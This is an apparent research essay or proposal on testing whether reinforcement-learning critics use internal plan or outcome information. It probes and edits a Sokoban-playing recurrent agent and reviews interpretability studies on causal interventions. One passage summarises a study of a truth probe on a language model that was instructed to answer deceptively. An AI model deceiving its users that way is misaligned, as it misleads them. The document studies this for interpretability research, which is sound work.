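The agent is a recurrent network called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three layers, and each layer's hidden state holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the map of one of these numbers across all the squares. Before each move the network runs its three layers three times, and information passes between neighbouring squares on every run. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

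*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* studies a version of the network with 1.29 million parameters. The network's last layer feeds 256 units. One linear head computes the policy's action probabilities from these units, and another computes the critic's value estimate. The policy and the critic therefore share almost the whole network, and a plan that guides the policy could be represented in the shared layers without affecting the value estimate.

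### Decoding a route and changing it

Bush and colleagues gave every square of the board two labels. One records whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, in which direction. The other records whether, and in which direction, the agent will push a box off the square. Each label has five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

Their smallest probes had 160 weights and received only the 32 numbers for the square being classified. They scored the probes with F1 because most squares belong to the "never" class. For each class, F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table shows F1 averaged over the five classes, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the layer with the best one-square probe.

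| Label | Agent's activity, one square | Observation, one square | Agent's activity, 3×3 squares | Observation, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next move onto the square | 86 | 23 | 89 | 46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 93 | 25 | 95 | 52 |

The one-square observation baseline is very weak because a single square shows nothing of its surroundings. The 3×3 baseline is fairer and still leaves a gap of more than 40 points, although a nonlinear baseline would be stricter. Probes on the agent's own activity improve little with the wider view, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square. Probes for the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead beat their baseline only slightly. The plan thus looks more like a map of arrows than a list of moves, so an edit to the plan has to change the arrows on the map.

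To change the agent's plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the unedited agent takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route at every step, and added the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They compared trained probes with random ones of similar length.

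| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained (%) | Agent's route: random (%) | Box's route: trained (%) | Box's route: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results with random vectors varied widely between the five sets, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's route. The evidence for the box's route is therefore much stronger in layer 3 than in layer 1. In the examples shown, the probes also decoded a plan that followed the long route after successful edits, so the agent was not taking that route by chance.

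### Decodable features with little effect

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* ran a harder test on standard levels that require long-term planning. It edited one square at a time, using the adaptive steering formula with the strength that worked best for each probe, and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match the edit.

| Decoded feature | F1 | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
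|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The average effect is the share of all edits that worked. Some edits steered the agent toward a bad move, such as pushing a box against a wall that the box would later have to leave, and the agent tended not to follow these edits. To account for this, the best-case score for a box counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious deadlock.

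Allowing three attempts also raises the score automatically. If each attempt works 7.1% of the time and no two succeed in the same state, three attempts would score 21.3%, close to the 20.7% for the agent's direction. The 20.7% is therefore not evidence of a stronger effect. The box result is more impressive because a single attempt works about half the time.

Again, how easily a feature can be decoded is a poor guide to how much effect editing it has. The next box is slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction, but editing it has a slightly smaller effect. Box direction is only 12 points easier to decode than the next box, but editing it has an average effect nine times as large.

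But the low scores don't show that the agent ignores its planned path, because Bush and colleagues redirected that path in at least 90% of their levels. They edited many squares throughout the episode, on levels designed to offer a second route, whereas the single-square edits left contradictory information everywhere else on the board. When those edits stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A critic test has to deal with the same problem. If the network repairs its plan before the value is read, the critic will appear not to use the plan.

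### The channels that carry the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network and found that its plan can be read from its channels without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, high activity at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square.

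They checked this classification by wiping what the channels remembered from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute their short-term activity. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

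They then edited the channels directly. The scores below count any of the alternative actions as a success, so they correspond to the best-case scores above.

| Edited information | Along the probe direction (%) | In the channels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent direction | 20.7 ± 0.7 | 53.2 ± 2.1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan, as well as on those that carried it. The agent results support this well. The box results add little, because their uncertainty ranges overlap. The probe scores come from the earlier experiment on hard levels, so a difference in levels may explain some of the gap. The agent channels are probably more important than the 53.2% figure suggests, since they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

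Four other channels spread the agent's next action across the whole board just before the heads read it. Editing them changed the action 99.7% of the time. The edits controlled the policy almost perfectly, but this result doesn't show whether they changed the value estimate at all.

### Does the critic count squares?

The critic's value estimate is easy to decode. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from each layer's activity. Probes given a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in that output. Probes given only each channel's average over the board explained 95.2% to 99.5%, and probes given one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%.

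Averaging over the board keeps the amount of activity but discards its location. The paper therefore suggests that these probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, since the length of the remaining route almost determines the value. Taufeeque and colleagues later made the same conjecture about the critic, suggesting that it likely counts the active squares in the path channels.

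The conjecture fits the findings about the plan. Activity in the path channels doesn't weaken as a route gets longer, so its strength at one square doesn't indicate how far the agent has to go. The policy doesn't require this information. The network extends routes from the boxes and targets a few squares at a time and usually adopts whichever route connects first, which tends to be the shortest, without comparing their lengths. But predicting discounted reward requires the length, and adding up the active squares would be a simple way for the critic to compute it.

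The high figures for variance explained are weaker evidence than they seem. The probes were trained to predict the critic's own output, so they would succeed just as well if the network had computed the value in some other way and stored it in a few channels. Averaging also preserves the number of boxes still off their targets, which falls as the level nears completion, so a probe could use that count instead.

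Ordinary episodes could provide a first check, because an agent that walks down a corridor and back takes two steps for most of the squares it visits. If the critic counts squares instead of steps, it should overvalue levels with this kind of backtracking compared with levels that take the same number of steps without revisiting any squares.

A search of preprints found no study that edited this agent's plan and recorded the critic's value. In the closest recent work, Naderi and colleagues changed the Crafter critic's observations rather than its internal plan. They note that earlier counterfactual studies in reinforcement learning focused on the policy.

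### Predicting the value of a longer plan

The following test is a proposal, and its numbers are the author's own calculation from the published rewards. The agent loses 0.1 at every step. Putting the last box on its target earns 1 for the box and 10 for the level, and the discount factor is 0.97. If only one box is left and the agent will finish in n steps, the value is

V(n) = 11 × 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97ⁿ⁻¹)

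| Steps to the finish | Value | Change from 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.49 | 0 |
| 12 | 6.85 | −0.64 |
| 14 | 6.25 | −1.24 |
| 16 | 5.68 | −1.81 |
| 20 | 4.65 | −2.84 |

Lengthening the plan from 10 steps to 20 should therefore lower the value by about 2.84, with about 2.2 due to discounting and the rest to step penalties. The intermediate lengths matter because a critic whose output changes merely because it was edited is unlikely to match the predicted values at every length.

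These values hold only if the agent always finishes. An agent that runs out of time accumulates about 3.2 in discounted penalties, so a 10% risk of failure would lower the value at 10 steps from 7.49 to about 6.42. The test should therefore use easy levels. The agent solves 99.3% of the ordinary test levels but only 76.6% of the medium ones.

As in the coin-and-key example, researchers should then replace these values with the critic's own by averaging its output over one-box states with the same number of steps left. If the output averages 7.2 with 10 steps left and 4.9 with 20, the predicted fall is 2.3. Researchers should also label the squares as Bush and colleagues did, to confirm that the plan has the expected length before and after the edit.

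At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for planning. Those steps won't appear in its plan, so they could distort the step counts. Forcing the agent to stand still for the first six steps removes about 75% of these early circles and gives the plan time to settle.

### Making the network choose the long route

The levels need three boxes already on their targets and a fourth with two routes to the last target, one taking 10 steps and the other 20. They also have to fit the original 10×10 board, which includes the outer wall, because the value head accepts only that size.

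Taufeeque and colleagues have already demonstrated a suitable edit, though only on one level, which had routes of 7 and 13 squares. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting hidden state, leaving a gap of two squares in each. The network completed both routes but kept the longer one. When they left out a third square from the long route, the network chose the short one instead. Omitting one more square from the starting state therefore changed which plan the network adopted, while the board stayed the same.

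The two runs make a good matched pair for testing a critic. The researcher would wait until only one route remained active, then read the critic's value estimate in each run. If each square on that level takes one step, the values should be 8.52 for the short route and 6.54 for the long one. The actual step counts will be higher wherever the agent has to walk around the box to push it in a new direction, so they should come from recorded episodes.

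With this method, the network produces the final activity itself, so that activity is less likely to be unnatural than if the researcher wrote in a finished plan. But the network also has time to change other things. In a second version of the test, the researcher should write the long route into the path channels of all three layers just before the last run through the network, and read the value straight afterwards.

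Editing only the last layer would be simpler but may miss part of the plan. That layer has labelled channels for pushing boxes up, left and right, but none for pushing them down. Some of its other channels combine several directions, and the critic may use those. Many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so an edit must be shifted the same way or it will draw the route through a wall.

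### Controls and possible results

A fall of 2.84 would show that the value depends on the plan, but not that the critic counts squares. Three other edits can help test whether it does. The table gives the predicted value after each edit, assuming one planned square per step.

| State of the plan | Critic counts active squares | Critic uses the length of the chosen route | Critic ignores the plan |
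|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step route | 7.49 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| 20-step route | 4.65 | 4.65 | 7.49 |
| Different 10-step route | 7.49 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| Two 10-step routes, both active | 4.65 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| 10-step route with five squares missing | 9.27 | Not above 7.49 | 7.49 |

Switching the plan to a different route of the same length changes about as much activity as a test edit but should leave the value unchanged. If the value also falls after this switch, the critic is reacting to the disturbance. Random edits are a weaker control because they don't produce a valid plan.

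The network normally suppresses one of two competing routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. A critic that counts squares should then give a value close to that of a 20-step plan, apart from the few squares the routes share. The same may happen without an edit, because two equally good routes are often both active for the first few runs through the network. The value should then start too low and rise when one route disappears.

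Deleting squares from the route gives the most distinctive prediction. A broken route can't deliver a box, so a critic that checks whether the plan works should lower its estimate or leave it unchanged, while one that counts squares should raise it by 1.78. In this test, the researcher has to read the value immediately, before the network fills the gap.

The test also needs a change that any accurate critic should detect. Putting a wall across the short route forces the agent to take the long one, so the value should fall by about the same 2.84. If it doesn't, the critic hardly distinguishes the two lengths on these levels, and the plan edits can't show whether the plan drives the value.

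The wall might lower the value even though switching the plan doesn't. In that case, if the probes still decode the long route and the agent goes on to follow it, the critic probably gets the distance from the board's layout or from channels outside the plan. If the network has already returned to the short route, the edit failed and the result isn't evidence about the critic.

A fall much larger than 2.84 would suggest a different error. A level the agent can no longer solve has a value of about −3.2, so a drop from 7.49 towards that figure would mean the critic treats the edited plan as a failure rather than a detour.

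The two versions of the edit could also give different results. The value might fall when the network chooses the long route itself but not when the researcher writes that route in at the last moment. In that case, the critic may depend on a stored value that the network updates more slowly than the plan. To test this, the researcher could hold the plan in place and read the value again after one or two more runs.

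Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels in four more independently trained networks, so researchers could repeat the test on five critics. Testing the agent that Bush and colleagues trained would be a less direct replication. That agent loses only 0.01 per step, so the predicted values become 8.28 and 6.01, and the predicted fall becomes 2.26. Its value head also receives board information through a connection that bypasses the recurrent layers, so its critic could estimate the distance without using the plan.

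## Judging the result when the value moves and when it does not

Suppose a researcher makes an edit that gives a coin state the decoded outcome of a key state. The critic's value estimate should fall from 9.2 to 2.8, but it stays at 9.2. The critic may not use the outcome information, but a faulty edit could produce the same result. A fall to 2.8 wouldn't be conclusive either, because the edit may have changed something else that the critic uses.

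### Why the value might stay the same

Researchers can conclude that the critic doesn't use the outcome information only after ruling out other explanations. A good first step is to replace the coin in the game with a key at the same distance. If the value also stays at 9.2, the critic doesn't respond to the outcome, so the edit had no such response to detect. If the value falls to 2.8, the critic responds either to the outcome or to the object's appearance, and the edit didn't change whatever produces that response.

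If the value does not move, the critic may contain a second copy of the outcome, like the earlier critic that bases its value on the larger of two copies. To check for this, researchers can remove the edited directions from the activity, train a new probe on what remains, and edit any copy it finds together with the first.

Later layers can also rebuild the outcome information from other information, such as the positions of the agent and the coin. The researcher can check for this by probing each later layer. If the decoded chance of the coin is 0.1 just after the edit and 0.8 two layers later, the researcher can repeat the edit at those layers to hold it at 0.1, then read the value again.

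The critic may store the outcome in a nonlinear code, while the linear probe reads a trace that no later layer uses. For example, two units might have the same sign in coin states and opposite signs in key states. Each unit then averages zero for both outcomes, so an edit along the difference in means would not change this code. A nonlinear probe on the edited activity can detect the remaining code. Another check is to swap a whole block of activity between matched states, which transfers every code in the block. The result of the swap is informative only if other connections bypass the block.

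If the value does not move, the edit may be in the wrong layer. A critic might convert the outcome into a value in layer 3 and still carry the outcome, unused, in layer 6. Swapping the outcome in layer 3 would then change the value, but swapping it in layer 6 would not. Researchers should therefore run the swap at every layer, with a probe fitted to each.

Finally, the edit may be too weak. If it was meant to lower the chance of the coin from 0.9 to 0.1 but only lowered it to 0.8, the predicted fall in value is 0.8 instead of 6.4. The probe that supplied the direction can't measure this fairly, because moving along its direction always changes its score. The researcher should measure the change with a second probe, trained on other episodes, and use that measurement to recalculate the predicted fall.

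### What a "no" requires

Even after these checks, an unchanged value means little unless the method can detect an effect that exists. A positive control tests this by applying the same kind of edit to a feature with a known effect. Suppose moving the object further away in the game lowers the value by 1. Swapping the decoded distance, in the same layer and by the same method, should then also lower it by about 1. A control feature with a much larger effect would be less useful, because a method that detects a fall of 6 could still miss a fall of 0.5.

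Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show what happens when such a control fails. They studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. On a synthetic task, a probe placed just before the model named a wrong candidate identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but identified the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. To test whether the decoded information controlled what the model wrote, they steered the model's activity towards other candidates.

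The researchers planned in advance to check whether steering changed the model's answer when applied at the point where the model writes it, where an effect should be easiest to produce. It changed none of 400 answers. The steering code did work, since the same method changed the next word or word fragment in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere in the text. By their own rule the experiment was "uninterpretable", so they drew no causal conclusion in either direction. Without the check, they could easily have reported that the model doesn't use the decoded information.

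Han and colleagues then replaced the model's whole activity in one layer with its activity from just before it mentioned another candidate. The model named that other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activity came from a random position. The eventual answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any edit. They don't conclude that the answer is independent of the swapped activity, though this looks like good evidence for it, because they hadn't decided beforehand how small a change would count as none.

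That threshold is the smallest effect of interest. If the predicted fall for a critic is 6.4, a researcher might decide that a change smaller than 0.64, a tenth of the prediction, is too small to matter. The researcher can then answer "no" only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.64 and 0.64.

| Change in value | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 | No effect large enough to matter |
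| −0.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| −0.1 | −1.5 to 1.3 | Cannot tell |
| −3.0 | −3.6 to −2.4 | An effect about half as large as predicted |

The threshold also determines how much data the test needs. If the change has a standard deviation of 2 across levels, 100 levels give a margin of error of about 0.4, which is small enough. With 20 levels the margin is about 0.9, so even an average change of exactly zero couldn't justify a "no".

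*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), has this problem. A small language model solved arithmetic puzzles, and a probe almost perfectly separated its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Steering along the probe direction at three strengths changed accuracy by −7.2, +2.1 and −3.1 percentage points relative to random directions. They conclude that the direction has no causal effect. But they tested only 97 partial solutions, so the margin of error is roughly 14 points if the results for the probe and random directions are independent. The data count against a very large effect but don't rule out a 10-point effect.

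They then trained the model further, rewarding it for a high probe score, and found that steering along the same direction now raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random direction did. An unrelated direction that also correlated with correctness had no such effect. Training could plausibly make a network start using a direction it previously ignored, which would matter for critics because they usually keep training alongside the policy. But a difference of 8 points would be within the margin of error for a sample of that size.

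The probes used to check an edit need their own control. Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the model's activity and weakened it until their probe could barely detect it.

| Strength of the added signal | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full | 97.5 |
| One tenth | 31.7 |
| About one thirtieth | 24.9 |
| None | 22.1 |

The probe could therefore detect fairly weak signals of that kind, but a weaker natural signal, or one in a different form, could still have been present. On a second task, the probe failed to detect the added signal at one tenth of full strength. In another experiment, only 2 of 12 probes improved on their own training data, and the researchers reported no result because a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing. Similarly, a new probe's failure to find the outcome in a critic after erasure is informative only if the same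 kind of probe can find it in the unedited activity.

### Completeness and selectivity

When the value changes, researchers need to know how thoroughly the edit changed the outcome information and how much else it changed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these completeness and selectivity. They measure both with validation probes, which are not used to design the edit.

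For a swap between two outcomes, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended outcome. For erasure, the ideal reading is 50%, and

completeness = 1 − 2 × |probability − 0.5|

A probe that still gives the coin 60% after erasure therefore implies a completeness of 0.8. Selectivity concerns a feature that the edit should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − (change in that feature's probability / largest possible change)

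Suppose a validation probe gives an 80% chance that the object is near, and an edit lowers this to 60%. The probability could have fallen by at most 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a measure of reliability, their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The table applies these formulas to a coin state in which the key initially has a probability of 0.1.

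| Edit | Probability of key | Probability of near | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Weak but precise | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Strong but imprecise | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

An intervention that does nothing would score 0.55 with an ordinary average but 0.18 with the harmonic mean. The swap formula treats certainty as the goal, but if the donor state gives the key 0.9, a perfect swap reaches only 0.9. The donor's own reading is therefore a better target for a critic.

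The most reliable edit in the table may not be the best one for testing a critic. Suppose the critic ignores the outcome but adds 4 points times the probability that the object is near. The strong edit then lowers the value by 0.8, entirely through its unintended effect on that probability, while the weak edit leaves the value unchanged. If the critic ignored distance, this side effect would not change the value. It is therefore worth converting each unintended change into value, using that feature's effect in the game, and subtracting the total from the measured change in value before comparing the result with the prediction.

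Canby and colleagues tested several editing methods on BERT, using sentences in which the verb had to agree with a singular or plural subject. The edits were meant to leave unchanged whether another noun, just before the verb, was singular or plural. They trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, so that a probe for one couldn't succeed by relying on the other. No method was reliable in every layer. Linear edits worked better in later layers and nonlinear edits in early and middle ones, so a null result in one layer may reflect the choice of method.

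Erasure was also far less reliable than swaps, which replaced one value with another. This is a reason to give a swap more weight than an erasure when the two disagree in a critic, although the evidence comes from one model and one grammatical task. Selectivity tests also don't cover correlates that nobody measured.

### Activity outside its normal range

An edit can also change the value by producing activity that never occurs in the critic in ordinary states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* notes that some patching experiments make edits as large as multiplying a feature by 15.

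Measuring the distance between edited and ordinary activity works poorly as a check. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested it by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them. They did this for 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb.

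Each distance measure was scored by how often it ranked an edit whose success depended on a hidden pathway above one whose success was genuine. Guessing would score 50%. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest ordinary activity scored between 21% and 46%, so the misleading edits were, if anything, closer to ordinary activity than the genuine ones. On the verb task, the distance never scored above 62%. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that an edit to a critic is safe.

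Nadaf's software for reward models has a related problem. It flags a patch if its distance from the mean, scaled by the usual variation in each direction, exceeds 2, and treats a flagged patch as harmful if it also changes the score by at least 10% of the original gap. In a layer with 256 units, ordinary activity typically has a scaled distance of about 16, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. The threshold should be set from ordinary states that weren't used to fit the measure. The second condition doesn't help much, because a genuine swap of the outcome should also change the score a lot.

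Liu and Chen propose examining the layers after the edit instead. They rerun the edited network while keeping each later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measure how much of the effect disappears. When individual units in the hidden pathway left their normal range, this test scored between 82% and 100%. The high scores are partly due to the test's design, since it suppresses the kind of activity they had planted. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the test scored between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. A version that also compared combinations of units did better in most of those cases.

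For a critic, taking ranges only from states with the same output could hide the problem, because forcing every unit into the range it has in states worth 9.2 can itself push the value towards 9.2. This happens with the misleading patch in the swapping section, where those ranges leave the patched key state at 9.2, while ranges from all ordinary states return it to 2.8. The wider ranges are therefore the better choice. If they lower the value from 9.2 to 4, then 5.2 points of the 6.4-point rise from 2.8 to 9.2 depended on abnormal activity.

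Searching for an effective direction increases the risk. On the pronoun task, when the hidden pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of the successful edits found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on the verb task did so when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. The problem may therefore be rare for well-chosen edits but common when a search can't use those directions.

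Another option is to keep the edit close to ordinary activity from the start. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) follows a curve through the activity that real inputs produce, instead of a straight line. If ordinary states lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight path from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through (0, 0), which no ordinary state occupies, while the curved path stays on the circle and passes through (0, 1). If the critic's value follows the prediction along the curve but changes erratically along the straight line, the erratic changes are probably a response to abnormal activity.

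### Features that move the probe more than the output

Even when a direction has a real effect, researchers can misidentify the features that produce that effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements using the activity of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and had to reply "True" or "False".

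They used a sparse autoencoder to express the activity as 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe direction and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Then they removed different parts of the activity and counted how many answers flipped.

| Removed from the activity | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
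| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
| 16 random features | 0.7 |

The model does seem to use something along this direction. But removing the features most aligned with the probe had only about half the effect of removing those that were also influential, even though it was the larger edit. It removed 13.9% of the activity's length, compared with 5.7%, and changed the probe's reading more than three times as much. A large change in a probe's reading therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in a critic's value.

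The 16 aligned features are a much fairer comparison than the random ones. Most of the random features are probably inactive for any given statement, so removing them changes almost nothing.

Counting flips also misses part of the effect. Tiwari and colleagues found no flips in two of their twelve statement categories, and suggest that the model's preferences there were too strong for a small edit to reverse.

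When they removed the 16 features that were high in both rankings, 86 of the 90 flips among 800 statements went from "True" to "False". They interpret this as the loss of evidence for "True". But their edit set the features to zero rather than to their averages, so it may also have removed a constant push towards "True" that didn't depend on the statement.

Removing 96 of the features that were high in both rankings gave a flip rate of 31%, but removing 126 gave only 10%, because the later ones pushed the answer the other way. These results come from one layer of one model, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to critics.

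### "Value neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) edited activity that predicts value. They trained probes to predict from a language model's activity whether it would solve a problem. In each layer, they labelled the 1% of neurons with the largest probe weights "value neurons". They then set these neurons to zero in one layer at a time and tested the model on mathematics problems. The unedited model solved 75.2% of them.

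| Edited layer | Value neurons zeroed (%) | Random neurons zeroed (%) | Neurons chosen by a pruning method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

These neurons matter to the model's performance. The result doesn't show that the edit changed a value estimate, because the model has no value head and Xu and colleagues measured only whether it solved the problems. Zeroing the neurons could have disrupted the model's arithmetic or its reading of the question without changing any forecast of success. If the internal forecast did fall, the drop could have been accurate, because the damaged model was less likely to succeed.

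Comparing reasoning with factual recall further tests whether the neurons are specific to reward. Zeroing them in layer 2 lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by between 16.0 and 40.2 percentage points. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. This makes general damage less likely, but answer length could explain some of the difference. If the edit causes a fatal error at 0.1% of words, it ruins about 39% of 500-word answers but only 0.5% of five-word answers.

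Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activity, so setting them to zero can be a bigger change than zeroing typical neurons. They compared the value neurons with four groups chosen for known extremes, such as very large activations. Zeroing the most harmful of these groups lowered mathematics accuracy only to 65.8%. But they ran this comparison only in layer 2, where zeroing the value neurons had its mildest effect, so it does not explain the fall to 1.2% in layer 5. In layer 3, zeroing the neurons chosen by the pruning method, which takes the size of the activity into account, also lowered accuracy considerably.

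The method for choosing neurons can change the conclusion in other ways. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or to English. When it ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's predictions, it could reliably locate only Chinese. When it ranked them by activity alone, Chinese and English each passed in 7 of 9 models.

Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but don't report its findings. Until those are available, the replication can't count as evidence for or against the value neurons.

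### Edits to trained value models

A more direct test would zero the same share of neurons in a trained critic and run it on stored, partly written answers. Suppose the unedited model succeeds 75% of the time when it continues from a certain point, and the edit lowers the critic's estimate there from 0.75 to 0.40. The edit has changed the estimate but not the model's ability, because the success rate comes from the unedited model. No published study appears to have done this, or to have erased or swapped outcome information in a trained language-model critic and recorded the critic's value estimates.

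Reward models are the closest substitute for critics, but they score a finished answer and don't forecast future reward. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) removed neurons associated with helpfulness and harmlessness from several trained reward models and found that setting the neurons to zero gave more stable results than setting them to their averages. The argument for mean-preserving erasure would lead us to expect the opposite, so a test on a critic should report results from both methods.

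Other studies find value information outside a critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trained a small estimator on a language model's hidden activity and used it in place of a separate critic. In a mathematics setting, the model trained this way scored higher than one trained by PPO with a critic of the same size as the model. The actor's activity evidently contains useful information about value, but this result doesn't show whether the actor uses it.

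*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) edited a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones in a language model trained by reinforcement learning on mazes. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the actions the model announced for good and bad cues by 19%, and removing random directions didn't have the same effect. This is reasonable evidence that the policy partly uses the direction, though most of the difference comes from elsewhere. The study measured actions, so it doesn't show whether a critic's value would change.

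### From results to verdicts

Erasing a signal and swapping it can give different results even when both edits work properly. Suppose a critic has two copies of the outcome, z₁ and z₂, each +1 for the coin and −1 for the key. It outputs 9.2 if z₁ + 0.5z₂ is positive and 2.8 if it is negative. Erasing z₁ sets it to 0, which leaves the sign of the sum unchanged, so the value stays the same. Swapping z₁ to its value for the other outcome reverses the sign, so the value switches too. The erasure alone would wrongly suggest that the critic doesn't use z₁ in ordinary states.

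Sparse autoencoders can produce a similar disagreement. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained them on a small network whose true features were known. Some pairs of true features pointed in exactly opposite directions, and an autoencoder feature could lie along their shared line while responding to only one of them. The autoencoder feature never became active for the other, so removing it had exactly zero effect there, yet steering along its direction worked. Before switching off a "coin ahead" feature, a researcher should therefore confirm that it is active in coin states.

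Erasure, swapping and steering don't confirm each other independently when they all use the same direction. The misleading direction from the swapping section passes all three internal tests, although that critic uses only distance. Erasure along it moves both values to 6, a swap exchanges 9.2 and 2.8, and steering can raise the key state's value to 9.2. Replacing the coin with a key at the same distance leaves the value at 9.2, which shows that the value doesn't depend on which object is present.

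The table assumes that researchers match states on known correlates such as distance, confirm each edit with new probes, and include random and unrelated edits for comparison. A verdict of "no" also requires a successful positive control and an interval within the smallest effect of interest. If two erasers give different results, the erasure column should use the result from the one that does less collateral damage. "Gap closes" means coin and key states no longer differ in value.

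| Erase | Swap | Steer | Change the game | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | As predicted | As predicted | As predicted | The critic uses the outcome information |
| No change | As predicted | As predicted | As predicted | The critic uses it, and another copy probably takes over after erasure |
| Gap closes | As predicted | No change | As predicted | The critic probably uses it, and the steering direction is probably wrong |
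| Gap partly closes | Part of the predicted change | Part of the predicted change | As predicted | The edited information explains part of the value, or the edits are incomplete, as with the buzzsaws |
| Gap closes | No change | No change | No change | The critic uses something that correlates with the outcome |
| Gap closes | As predicted | As predicted | No change | The edits probably create their own effect |
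| No change | No change | No change | No change | The critic doesn't use the outcome information |
| No change | No change | No change | As predicted | Cannot tell: the critic may use another copy, layer or code, or only the object's appearance |
| No change, and the positive control fails | No change, and the positive control fails | No change, and the positive control fails | Any result | Cannot tell from the edits: the method may be unable to detect an effect |
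| Same as random edits | Same as random edits | Same as random edits | Any result | Cannot tell from the edits: general damage may explain the change |
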